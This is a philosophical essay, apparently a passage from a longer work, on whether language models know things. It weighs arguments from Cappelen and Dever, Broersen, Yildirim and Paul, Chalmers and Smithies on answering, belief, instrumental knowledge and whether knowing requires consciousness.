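They also imagine a man called Adam, who agrees that a chatbot has correctly answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They ask how Adam ever finds out what other people know. If he makes an exception for chatbots, he needs a reason. They add that without knowledge the chatbot's success would look like a fluke. But a timetable's accuracy is no fluke, and we explain it without supposing that the timetable knows anything.

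These links can also be used to cast doubt on the initial observation. If answering requires intentions, someone who is sure that chatbots have no intentions can infer that they don't really answer questions. Cappelen and Dever reason in the other direction. They doubt that desire requires pleasure, but if it did, they would sooner conclude that language models feel pleasure than that they have no desires. The argument therefore depends heavily on how sure we can be of the initial observation.

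### A train line that answers

Suppose a railway has an automatic telephone line. A caller says "last train" and "Berlin", and a recorded voice replies, "The last train to Berlin leaves at 22:14." The line does this for every station and time of day, and is always right. If this counts as answering questions, the second link implies that the line knows a good deal about trains. Most people who deny that a timetable knows anything would presumably say the same about the line.

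Cappelen and Dever would probably deny that the train line answers anything. They say the same of ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which they think never said anything and only produced canned text. They also think callers soon notice when they are talking to an automated menu. So they must be using "answer" in a demanding sense, in which answering a question requires understanding it and telling somebody something. Answering in this sense may well imply knowing, but a sceptic won't agree that anyone has observed a chatbot doing it. If "answer" only means responding with correct information, everyone can observe chatbots doing it, but the train line does it too. The argument needs one sense of "answer" that makes both premises true, and the sceptic can reasonably doubt that there is one.

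Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely when they say that chatbots answer questions. Someone who says that her refrigerator is angry will take it back when challenged and explain that the ice machine keeps turning off. But someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it, and may add that it gave her several routes. Loose talk also comes in degrees, so we can say that dinner will be ready in an hour or in *roughly* an hour. But if we say that a chatbot "roughly answered" a question, we mean that its answer was a little off the point, and we can't mean that it did something rather like answering. And in "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude", "answered" should mean the same thing for both.

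These tests are good evidence that people mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that they are attributing a mind, because statements about the train line pass them too. A caller who says that the line told her the departure time won't take it back, and "The clerk told me 22:14, and so did the timetable" is a normal sentence. "Tell" seems to have a literal sense that applies to signs and recordings. "Know" is different, because "The clerk knows when the last train leaves, and so does the timetable" sounds like a joke. If we replace the timetable with a chatbot, some people will accept the sentence and others won't, which is the disagreement we began with.

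Another suggestion, which Fintan Mallory developed in 2023, is that users are pretending, like children at a tea party who treat leaves as cups. Cappelen and Dever object that children can stop the game or change its rules. If a stick breaks in a pretend sword fight, they can decide whether the sword has broken too. But users can't decide that a chatbot has asked about their favourite Hitchcock film when it writes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. This seems right, but readers can't choose what a timetable means either, and they aren't attributing a mind to it.

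Cappelen and Dever's more basic point is that we don't need a theory of language or mind to recognise an instance of either. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. Cappelen and Dever think people are extremely good at telling what has a mind, and would put our success rate well over 99%. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker. But until recently, nothing without a mind could keep up a long and varied conversation, so our record is little evidence of how well we would judge such a thing. They reply that our ability goes beyond recognising human bodies, because we also attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. In fiction, however, the author decides whether a creature has a mind, so these cases don't test whether we can tell.

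### Mechanisms and mistakes

Language models complete text, but it doesn't follow that they are "just autocomplete", as sceptics often call them. Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy, and it resembles the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but that doesn't mean he was just a basketball player. Similarly, a hundred-dollar bill is worth a hundred dollars even though it is made of dyed linen and cotton.

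A more careful sceptic adds that text prediction explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has given up her scepticism, and if it doesn't, she has assumed what she set out to prove. But she can avoid both problems by describing the behaviour neutrally, as producing suitable text in response to other text, and asking whether we need to mention knowledge to explain it.

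In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply that this version of the argument works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one, so that we can't accept both, and is also the better of the two. Often the explanations don't compete. A physiologist can explain in terms of nerves and muscles why the clerk said "22:14" without showing that she didn't know the time of the train. Facts about training needn't compete with mental explanations either. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is a piece of arithmetic, so a network could learn some arithmetic by learning to predict text.

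Even if the explanations do compete, the mechanical one may not be better. It assumes less, but that favours it only if the two are otherwise equally good. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "it's multiplying matrices" fits any output a model could produce, and so doesn't help us predict which one the model will produce. "It knows when the last train leaves" is more informative because it leads us to expect that the chatbot can also give the time in French, and that it will warn a traveller who can't reach the station before half past ten.

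Matrix multiplication is a weak rival explanation, though. The sceptic could instead say that the chatbot contains the information that the last train leaves at 22:14 and can retrieve it in many forms. We would then expect the same behaviour as if we said that the chatbot knows when the train leaves. The sceptic and the defender might agree about everything the chatbot will do and disagree only about whether such flexible retrieval amounts to knowing.

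Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's training sometimes explains away the appearance of a mental state. A model that has learned from people's descriptions of their experiences could write about its own experiences without having any. They therefore defend only a "modest inflationism", the view that the way people ordinarily talk gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, provided we can understand these states in an undemanding way. They urge more caution about attributing conscious experience, so their case for knowledge would be much weaker if knowing required it.

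Cappelen and Dever also object to what they call the performance–existence fallacy, inferring from a system's mistakes that it lacks a capacity altogether. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the record for crossing the English Channel on foot, and its answer was that Dave Yeates had done it in 1975 in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. When they then asked whether such a crossing was possible, its answer was no. They adapted the question from Douglas Hofstadter, who concluded from similar replies by an earlier model that it had no concepts at all. Cappelen and Dever respond that eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. They suggest that ChatGPT may have been so eager to answer that it produced nonsense when there was no correct answer.

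Mistakes can still be evidence that someone lacks knowledge. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other people's. The tutor should suspect that she has memorised the questions. But mistakes are better evidence about whether someone knows a particular fact than about whether they have a mind. A child who says that St. Louis is the capital of Missouri has a mind but doesn't know the state's capital.

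### What a model's evidence could be

Another objection is that a language model has no senses with which to gather evidence, and without evidence it can't have the justification that knowledge requires. Cappelen and Dever first reply that models can give reasons. When they asked ChatGPT whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it mentioned the band's distorted guitars and taboo subjects, and named the Ramones among the groups the band had inspired. But these reasons, like any rationale a model writes, may have played no part in producing the answer.

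A model's evidence is sometimes easy to identify. If a user tells ChatGPT the colour of her car and later asks what colour it is, the evidence is what she said. But ChatGPT can also say that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia when nobody in the conversation has mentioned it. Cappelen and Dever deny that the training texts told it this, because a network that doesn't yet understand English can't be told anything in English.

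Cappelen and Dever suggest that the model believes what it is disposed to say, and that this disposition is also its evidence. They compare it to our sense of grammar. English speakers can hear that "Uranium slither quickly" is wrong before they can explain why. They got this sense from long exposure to English, and it is evidence for them about what is grammatical. A language model got its dispositions from long exposure to text, so those dispositions might be evidence for it in the same way. Cappelen and Dever treat this as an open question, and say that the differences between the two kinds of training might matter.

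At least one difference between grammar and geography does seem to matter. English grammar depends on how English speakers talk, so their shared sense of it can hardly be badly wrong, whereas writing that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia doesn't make it so. A reliabilist has a simpler reply, that a reliable disposition can justify a belief whether or not we call the disposition evidence. A model could then be justified in its beliefs about capital cities but not in its beliefs about walking across the Channel.

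Cappelen and Dever also allow that a model may have evidence and justification only in an "extended sense". This weakens the case that models know things in the ordinary sense, because if knowing requires justification, then perhaps models also know things only in an extended sense.

### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Cappelen and Dever treat a chatbot's behaviour as evidence that it has a mind. Lederman and Mahowald relied on interpretivism, which holds that if attributing beliefs and desires to a chatbot explains its behaviour well, little more is needed for it to have them.

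Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining things the intentional stance. We can predict a chess program's next move without looking at its circuits or code. We assume it wants to win and has true beliefs about where the pieces are, then work out what a good player would do. Grzankowski and colleagues mention a related idea from Donald Davidson and David Lewis, that to have a mind is to be interpretable as largely rational and right about the world.

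Reliabilism assumes that a knower has beliefs, which a thermometer lacks. Interpretivism can give us grounds to attribute beliefs to a language model. Suppose an assistant finds that the 22:14 train to Berlin is full and books the traveller a seat on an earlier one. We can explain this by saying that it wanted to get the traveller to Berlin and believed the 22:14 was full. If that belief is true and came from an accurate database, a reliabilist could say that the assistant knew the train was full.

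Desires are harder to identify. If a chatbot says "22:14", it may believe this and want to help. But the reply would also fit a chatbot that believes the last train leaves at 21:50 and wants the traveller to miss it. We could tell which interpretation is better only by observing its behaviour over a longer period. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued that language models represent the world internally, according to several philosophical theories of representation. But they thought that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and they found the evidence for these inconclusive. An assistant that works through a long task gives an interpreter more evidence than a chatbot that only answers questions.

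Interpretivism may also set the standard for belief too low. Grzankowski and colleagues note that on a view like Dennett's, even a chess computer or a very simple chatbot might have beliefs. If an old chess computer has beliefs, we learn little about a language model from being told that it does too. On a stricter view, believing something might include feeling uncomfortable when the evidence is against it, as people usually do. We would have to decide which features of human belief are essential and which just happen to accompany it in people.

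### Reciting the rules of chess

We normally expect what someone knows to affect what they do. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, argues that this doesn't happen with chatbots. He grants that they have knowledge, but only in the way texts do, and he doubts that they believe anything. His position is a little like Adam's, except that he gives a reason for drawing the line where he does.

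Broersen's main example is chess. A chatbot can recite all the rules, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know. It may also play fairly well and then suddenly make an illegal move. He attributes this to the chatbot having learned to recite the rules from texts about chess, but to choose moves from records of games. Similarly, it might name the best opening against a certain famous player. If the user then claims to be that player and starts a game, the chatbot may not choose that opening.

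He contrasts chatbots with what older AI research called knowledge-based systems, which use their stored knowledge to decide what to do, so that different knowledge would probably have led to different behaviour. To show that chatbots lack this connection, he imagines training one on texts that state the rules of chess wrongly but record only legal games. It would learn to recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in it would register a conflict. He thinks ordinary chatbots seem consistent only because they learned from people who mostly do what they say, and that more training would hide the problem without solving it.

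A defender can reply that Broersen's thought experiment shows only that text prediction can produce a disconnected system, not that it always does. People can be disconnected too. Many English speakers say that a sentence should never end with a preposition, but still ask, "Who did you go with?" They learned the supposed rule at school and learned to speak by listening to others, much as Broersen's chatbot learned rules from one source and moves from another. We don't conclude that what these people know never guides what they say.

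Broersen considers the objection that people are inconsistent too. He answers that when someone points out the conflict, a person gives reasons or excuses, then changes what she does or says. A chatbot apologises because its developers trained it to, and may then repeat the mistake. This is a real difference if chatbots never correct themselves, but sometimes they seem to. Broersen would say that even then they are following learned patterns, and he accepts that this won't persuade anyone who cares only about behaviour. But if he treats every improvement as hiding the problem better, we can't settle the matter by counting illegal moves.

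As with tracking, a better test is to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Broersen concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that instructions in a prompt do give a chatbot knowledge on which it bases its behaviour. He thinks this only creates further possible conflicts, but the concession applies to much of what assistants do. If an earlier departure time in the railway's database leads the assistant to tell the traveller to leave her hotel sooner, the new information has guided its advice. To test what a network learned in training, an experimenter would have to change the network's statements about the rules of chess without changing what it learned from records of games, then see whether it plays differently.

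## The case for a separate kind of machine knowledge

A chatbot that recites the rules of chess and then makes an illegal move seems to know something about chess, though perhaps not what a chess player knows. The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, both at Yale, think this calls for a new term. In *From task structures to world models* (2024), they credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. They contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" that people have.

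### Balancing a box on a ball

In their preprint, Yildirim and Paul (2023) explain where instrumental knowledge could come from. Text on the internet contains many tasks. For instance, the abbreviation "TL;DR" often signals a summary, and a French sentence next to an English one may be its translation. A network can predict the next word better if it works out which task a text contains. Yildirim and Paul think that language models infer such tasks and use them to make predictions. Inferring a task takes more than the rules of a language, but it may take little knowledge of what the words are about. Most progress in machine translation, for example, came from better statistics, not from programs that analysed what sentences meant.

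According to the preprint, worldly knowledge requires a world model, which is a representation of objects, places or people that preserves their structure, including what causes what. For example, someone who wonders whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball can imagine both and see which one falls.

Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 this question ten times, and each time it correctly chose the ball on the box. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered eight times out of ten that a cube on a sphere is easier to balance. A person who pictured the objects would probably not make this mistake, because the situation is the same. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones.

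Two questions are weak evidence about GPT-4, a model from 2023, and no evidence about today's models. But the example shows how the two kinds of knowledge could differ in practice. If someone's answer depends on a picture of the situation, it should stay the same when the question is reworded without changing the situation.

A model could also have some of each kind. Yildirim and Paul think a network may recover parts of a world model because this helps it compress and predict text. They expect it to recover only as much as its common tasks require, since detailed world models take a lot of computation. A rough simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but tracing its exact path takes a finer one. So a language model should do well on questions that need only a rough simulation and be less reliable on those that need a detailed one.

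### Knowing where a garden is

Paul developed the proposal on her own in *The Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026. She starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's general definition of knowing as having information and being able to use it to guide action. By this definition, worms, ants and dogs can know things, as people can. An ant that walks straight home after a winding search for food has information about where its nest is and uses it to steer, whether or not the ant is conscious.

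Her example of a fact that a language model might know is that Koraku-en, a landscape garden in Japan, is in the city of Okayama. On her account, the model instrumentally knows this if:

1. Koraku-en is in Okayama;
2. the model instrumentally believes that it is;
3. the belief is justified, because it comes from reliable and proper use of the instrument, which is next-token prediction.

These conditions have the form of the traditional account, with a reliabilist view of justification. If we read instrumental belief in line with the general definition, the second condition requires more than a single right answer. Tokyo has a garden with a similar name, Koishikawa Korakuen. Suppose a model writes that Koraku-en is in Okayama but, when a visitor asks it to plan a day at the garden, sends her to Tokyo. Whatever information produced the first answer isn't guiding the plan. If the model had merely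 guessed among Japanese cities, the third condition would exclude its answer even if it were right.

The word "proper" in that condition is harder to interpret. Next-token prediction also produces fairy tales and dialogue for characters who get geography wrong, and a network that continues such texts well is using the instrument successfully, though not to produce truths. Proper use must therefore mean something like use for answering factual questions. That standard seems to come from the people who ask the questions and train the assistant. The standard can still be useful, since a railway also decides what counts as a clerk doing her job properly, but its source means reliable prediction alone doesn't provide the justification.

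The conditions also allow the kind of luck Gettier described, such as being right about when a train leaves only because an old timetable still happens to be correct.

### Two ways to divide knowledge

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa excludes such luck by requiring that a belief be true because of the believer's competence. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a belief that meets his requirement "animal knowledge". A person has "reflective knowledge" if she also competently grasps that her belief meets it.

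Paul's division cuts across Sosa's. The clerk could have animal knowledge of a departure time when she reads it, and reflective knowledge once she also understands why she can trust the timetable, though her source is the same. A dog that smells a rabbit has animal knowledge, but on Paul's scheme its knowledge would presumably be worldly, because it comes from perception. If a language model has beliefs that are true because of its competence, Sosa could put it in the same class as the dog, whereas Paul separates them. So someone who thinks that language models know things in a limited way could say that they have animal knowledge, and argue about whether they also have reflective knowledge, without inventing a new kind of knowledge for them.

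Piccinini and Hetherington offer another alternative, close to Paul's general definition. They reverse intellectualism by treating knowledge of a fact as a form of know-how, which includes knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, and use it to guide action. Stalnaker's definition doesn't require this grounding. Their view is about organisms with nervous systems. If it were applied to a language model, the main question would be whether text written by people who have been to Okayama is enough to ground what the model represents. If so, the model might simply know where the garden is. Otherwise it doesn't know, and calling its state instrumental knowledge wouldn't change that.

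### Maps, thermostats and coffee pots

Paul also replies to Goddu and colleagues, who compared language models to maps. Her general definition lets her resist the comparison. A map doesn't know the way home, because it contains information but can't use it to guide anything. An assistant with information about Okayama can use it to plan an itinerary, and will write a different one if the information changes.

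Goddu and colleagues would answer that the traveller uses the information and the model is her instrument. Yildirim and Paul instead treat the model as the user and next-word generation as its instrument. A bat uses echolocation to find moths, but it also does much more than echolocate. A pre-trained network only predicts tokens, so it is odd to say that it uses prediction as an instrument, because nothing else in the network could be the user. The description fits an assistant better, because an assistant that is booking a train can predict text to write a search query, read the result and decide which query to write next.

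A thermostat raises the opposite problem, because it seems to meet Stalnaker's definition. It has information about the temperature and uses it to control the heating, and McCarthy was willing to say that it has beliefs. A coffee pot that switches itself off when the coffee is ready seems to qualify too. Paul excludes both because they lack flexible, goal-directed behaviour.

She also rejects full interpretivism, on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. The thermostat shows why one might want a further condition. For someone who knows nothing about wiring, "it wants the room warmer" may be the best explanation available, but their ignorance can't give the thermostat a desire. Whether a system behaves flexibly, by contrast, depends on the system and not on the observer's knowledge of it.

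It is unclear how flexible a system must be to meet Paul's condition. Some thermostats learn when a household is usually out and turn the heating down then. Nematode worms can learn to avoid bacteria that have made them ill. Any line between the two is likely to look arbitrary, but that isn't a serious objection by itself. A line between short and tall people would look arbitrary too, yet some people are plainly tall. The condition would face a more serious objection if flexibility had nothing to do with knowing and were only a convenient way to exclude household appliances.

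A simple thermostat's reading is tied to one response. We can explain what it does by saying that it turns the heating on below 19 degrees, and mentioning what it knows or wants would add nothing. A clerk can use a departure time in many ways. To explain them all, we have to mention her information separately from her goals, because the same information serves different goals. This suggests a rough test for knowledge based on how many different goals a piece of information can serve.

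Language models do well on this test. The same information about Koraku-en can help a model answer a quiz question, plan a trip or write a story set in the garden, whereas an ant can't use the location of its nest in so many ways. It is less clear that a pre-trained network meets the other half of Paul's condition, that the behaviour be goal-directed. The network will say the garden is in Tokyo just as readily if the preceding text seems to come from a confused tourist. One could say that its goal is to continue the text well, but then it is guided by information about what such a tourist would write. The condition therefore excludes the thermostat for a good reason and may admit the assistant, but it doesn't clearly admit the assistant's underlying network.

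### Beliefs without a verdict

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, proposes terms that let researchers discuss what a system "believes" without first deciding whether it has a mind. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case. People usually think of these as mental states, which only a system with a mind could have. Chalmers suggests also speaking of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind or consciousness. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70.

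His purpose is partly practical. Researchers who examine a network's internal states may find that it represents an earthquake, but they also need to know whether it treats the earthquake as something that has happened or as a goal. They can investigate this without settling whether the network really believes or wants anything.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the systems we converse with have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, by a suitable method, as that of a system that believes it. Interpretivism defines belief this way, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. In a May 2026 lecture with the same title, he called language models "at least" quasi-agents, which allows that they may be more.

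One could similarly define quasi-knowledge as true quasi-belief that comes from a reliable process. A model that met Paul's conditions would probably have it. But Paul concludes that such a model has a kind of knowledge, while saying only that it has quasi-knowledge leaves open whether it knows anything.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that one could say ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about the person it was talking to, since it kept asking questions. He feels that ELIZA and a modern model differ in more than degree, and thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. The ELIZA objection is weaker than it looks, because ELIZA made no use of most of the answers, so interpreting it as wanting to know more soon fails to predict what it will do. Chalmers can agree that the question about real beliefs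 remains open. He treats finding out whether AI systems have genuine mental states as a further project, to which studies of their internal states might contribute.

Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-beliefs. During a single conversation, a company may compute one reply in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and it may switch from one model to another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that Chalmers's answer is a "thread", a sequence of running copies, each taking over the conversation from the one before. The drawback is that an individual may be spread over several machines and models.

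Treating the thread as the knower is natural for some facts but awkward for others. If a traveller mentions that she wants a window seat, only that conversation contains the information. Information about where the Koraku-en garden is depends on the weights, which serve millions of conversations at once. If the company switched to a smaller model halfway through, the thread could still know about the window seat but no longer know where the garden is. Paul's account attributes knowledge to the model, which suits the garden's location better than the traveller's seat preference.

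### A new kind or a new name

Chalmers thinks there are several notions close to our ordinary one of belief. Disputes about which of them is really *belief* would be at least partly verbal, but which systems have each of them could still be a substantive question. The same may be true of knowledge. Goddu and colleagues could accept that language models have what Paul calls instrumental knowledge, if that only requires reliably producing true text, and still deny that the models know anything.

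Yildirim and Paul nearly concede the point when they write that instrumental knowledge must include some worldly content to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense. A sceptic could reply that it isn't knowledge without such content, and Cappelen and Dever could reply that the word "instrumental" is unnecessary if the content is there. The new term doesn't settle this dispute, but it could still be useful if it picks out a state that behaves differently, as the example of the cube and the sphere was meant to show. Whether it does depends on how good language models' world models are.

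Yildirim and Paul discussed some evidence that networks can acquire world models from text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on more than a million sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello. It learned to continue games legally, and researchers could read the state of the whole board from its internal activity. When they altered the network's representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the new position, which suggests that it had a kind of world model and was using it.

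Yildirim and Paul doubted that this would carry over to the wider world. Othello is small enough for the training data to cover it densely, and each square has its own token, whereas people don't write about kitchens or cities so systematically. For models trained on ordinary text, they cited a study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which found a correlation of only about 0.2 between how the models represented colours and how similar the colours look to people. Yildirim and Paul gave weight to this result because the structure of colours is simple and people write about them a lot, although they also expected larger models to do better.

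More recent work gives models a little more credit. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes how researchers compared the internal states of several models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, as they processed sentences about commonplace, improbable and impossible events. According to its headline, the models understand the real world "on a basic level". But a model could tell impossible events from improbable ones without being able to simulate either. The result is compatible with Yildirim and Paul's view, which allows for partial world models. If these world models keep improving, instrumental knowledge will look more like an early stage of ordinary knowledge than a separate kind.

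Paul could avoid this by relying on another part of the contrast, that worldly knowledge comes from perception or other direct causal contact with the world. A network trained only on text could then never have worldly knowledge, whatever we discovered about its internal states. But much of what people know would also be hard to classify. Lupyan et al. (2026) note in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that our knowledge far exceeds our personal experience, largely because of language. Someone in Turin may know about Koraku-en only from reading, but she can understand what she reads using a world model built partly from gardens and cities she has seen. If that is why her knowledge counts as worldly, then contact matters because it helped her build the world model, and a network that built an equally good one from text would have a strong claim to the same kind of knowledge.

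## Whether knowing requires awareness

People often say that a chatbot can't know that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it isn't aware of anything. They could mean that it has no conscious experience, such as seeing a red light or feeling a headache. They could mean that it isn't aware of the fact, as a tourist may be unaware that the shops close on Sundays. Or they could mean that it isn't aware that it knows, and so can't tell what it knows from what it is guessing.

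These are different objections, because people can have one kind of awareness without another. A railway clerk in dreamless sleep has no experiences, but she hasn't forgotten when the last train leaves. Radford's quiz contestant Albert was awake, but if he knew when Queen Elizabeth died, he wasn't aware that he knew.

### Experience and blindsight

The philosopher Declan Smithies argues in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019) that nobody can have a justified belief without conscious experience. Part of his case rests on people with blindsight, who have damage to the part of the brain that first processes visual input. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes the most studied patient, GY, who lost nearly all of this area on the left side in a traffic accident at the age of eight. He says he has no vision to his right, and as a boy he used to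 walk into lamp-posts. But when experimenters show him something moving on that side and make him choose a direction, he is right almost every time in some conditions.

Smithies, in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, asks whether such patients know what is in front of them. They can find out from experimenters that their guesses are usually right, and then infer that the next one probably is too. But people don't normally need to infer that the lights are on, because they can see it. Smithies argues that the patients can't know in this direct way:

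1. The patients don't form beliefs about the blind area from the unconscious information alone. They guess when pressed, and are surprised to hear that they were right.
2. This reaction is perfectly rational, since what they have lost is sight, not the ability to reason.
3. If the unconscious information justified a belief, it would be less than fully rational to withhold that belief.
4. So the unconscious information doesn't justify a belief.

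A reliabilist might say that these patients fail to know only because they don't form beliefs. Smithies therefore imagines a patient with "super-blindsight", who finds himself believing that there is an X on his right, and is reliably correct. Smithies thinks this patient's beliefs are no better justified than the blindsight patients' guesses, and that having them makes him less rational than they are. He concludes that conscious experience is what's missing in both cases.

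Smithies also explains why experience should matter. When a woman sees that the lights are on, she can tell that she seems to see it, so her experience gives her a reason to believe that the lights are on and a reason to think this belief is justified. Unconscious information provides at most the first reason. If it could justify a belief by itself, a patient might be justified in thinking, "There is an X on my right, and I have no justification for believing so." Smithies thinks nobody could be justified in believing that.

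Smithies holds that philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically and functionally just like people but have no experiences, know nothing about the world. If language models have no experiences either, then by the same reasoning they know nothing, however accurate they are. In Ohio State University's *What Is It to Know Something, and Do Dogs Have Knowledge?*, Smithies says it is very plausible that a dog knows there is food in its bowl because it sees or smells it. On his view, whether the honeybee knows where the clover is would depend on whether bees have experiences.

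Blindsight may not be a good test of whether knowing requires awareness. Phillips argues that the patients do have conscious vision, but that it is very poor and they don't acknowledge it. People asked whether they saw something have to decide how strong an impression must be before they say yes. If GY sets a very high standard, he will keep saying that he saw nothing. But if he is asked which of two periods contained a flash, he can pick the one with the stronger impression, and his standard makes no difference. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reached a similar conclusion about another patient, while Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, dispute Phillips's account. If Phillips is right, real patients can't show what perception without experience would justify, and the argument depends on imaginary ones.

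Smithies stipulates that his patients see nothing in the blind area and have no views about their own reliability. Miyazono, in *Book Symposium*, objects that this mixes two groups, because the first two steps of the argument describe real patients and the third describes the stipulated ones. Real patients may hold back from forming beliefs because they think they are blind on that side, and that view of themselves would cancel a justification they otherwise had. Without it, they might form beliefs as readily as anyone else. This objection seems right, and it means the argument depends largely on super-blindsight, where readers have only their own judgement to go on. Someone who thinks reliability is enough for knowledge can judge that the super-blindsighted patient knows.

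According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research, a person with blindsight may steer around obstacles while walking through a room, even when nobody asks him to guess where they are. On the general definition that Paul borrows from Stalnaker, knowing is having information and being able to use it to guide action, so this person knows where the obstacles are. Smithies would say that the information guides the patient's movements without giving him a reason to believe anything.

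Howell, in his review of *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, accepts much of what Smithies says about people but thinks Smithies underestimates zombies. Unlike a blindsighted patient, a zombie lacks nothing that affects how it thinks and acts. Its perceptions affect it differently from its imaginings, as ours do, and when it says that it seems to see a light, it does so because it is in a state that represents a light. Howell asks why this state couldn't justify the zombie's beliefs, given that it does everything the experience does in us. He suspects that when we imagine taking the experience away, we also imagine taking away its effects, and so think of a creature much more limited than a zombie.

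Howell's point is good, but it doesn't directly support the claim that language models know things. They aren't zombies in this sense, because their internal workings are very unlike a person's. Someone who applied his reply to them would have to show that something in a model serves the function that experience serves in us, such as distinguishing what the model has found out from what it is making up.

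### Knowing while asleep

A person can know something without being conscious of it at the time, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that knowing requires awareness. A woman in a dreamless sleep still knows her own name. At any given moment, even a person who is awake is conscious of very little of what she knows. A clerk selling a ticket to Hamburg still knows when the last train to Berlin leaves.

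Smithies agrees in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that beliefs are not experiences and that they last through dreamless sleep. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to judge it true when one considers the question, and judging is a conscious event. A sleeping woman believes that her name is Anna because, if she were awake and someone asked, she would consciously judge that it is. A chatbot between conversations is somewhat like the sleeper, since its weights keep the disposition to write "Berlin" while nobody is using it. But if the chatbot has no experiences, it produces text when a question arrives without ever making the conscious judgment that the sleeper would make if she were awake.

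The ability to have a conscious thought matters here, whether or not it is used. If Anna dies in her sleep, she never again brings her name to mind, but she knew it until she died. So a defender of the chatbot can't answer Smithies by listing facts that people know and never think about. She has to say why this ability should matter more than the other abilities that usually come with belief. For example, if the clerk believes the train leaves at 22:14, she will also hurry at 22:10 and correct a colleague who says 22:40.

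In *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies considers cases in which behaviour doesn't reflect conscious judgement. One is Galen Strawson's story of the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who think about the weather all day but can't move or communicate. They seem to have beliefs, although they can't act on them. In another case, from Christopher Peacocke, an academic sincerely judges that foreign degrees are as good as domestic ones, but her votes on a hiring committee suggest otherwise. Many people would say that her votes show what she really believes. Smithies replies that she may have inconsistent beliefs, one of which appears in other settings. If she would never judge that foreign degrees are worse, he says, then she doesn't believe it and only acts as if she did.

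The Weather Watchers show at most that belief doesn't require behaviour, not that it requires conscious judgement. A chatbot is closer to the opposite case, with a lot of behaviour and perhaps no experience. Ned Block's example, which Smithies also discusses, is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Data works just as we do at the level of everyday psychology, but his brain is made of silicon, and Block thinks we have no idea how to find out whether he is conscious. Block would still say that Data has beliefs, because Data has states that play the right part in producing his behaviour. The rest of the crew would presumably go on asking Data what he knew without first settling whether he is conscious. Smithies would have to say that they can't tell whether Data knows anything until they settle that question.

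Overgaard and Salice, in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, apply a similar requirement to groups. They argue that nothing has a belief unless it is disposed to make a corresponding conscious judgement. On their view, if groups have no consciousness of their own, we can't mean it literally when we say that a company believes its rival is about to cut prices. Anyone who finds this plausible for companies has some reason to accept it for chatbots.

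Even if Smithies is right, concluding that no language model knows anything also requires the premise that no language model is conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody, including the experts, can be sure whether any of them is. Someone who accepts both Smithies's theory and Schwitzgebel's doubts should say that we can't tell whether chatbots know the capital of Germany, which is an awkward result for anyone who thinks the answer is obvious.

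### Being aware of a fact

"Aware" often has nothing to do with what someone is experiencing. A clerk might ask a passenger, for example, "Weren't you aware that the trains had stopped?" Paul Silva, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, published a book about this everyday notion in 2023.

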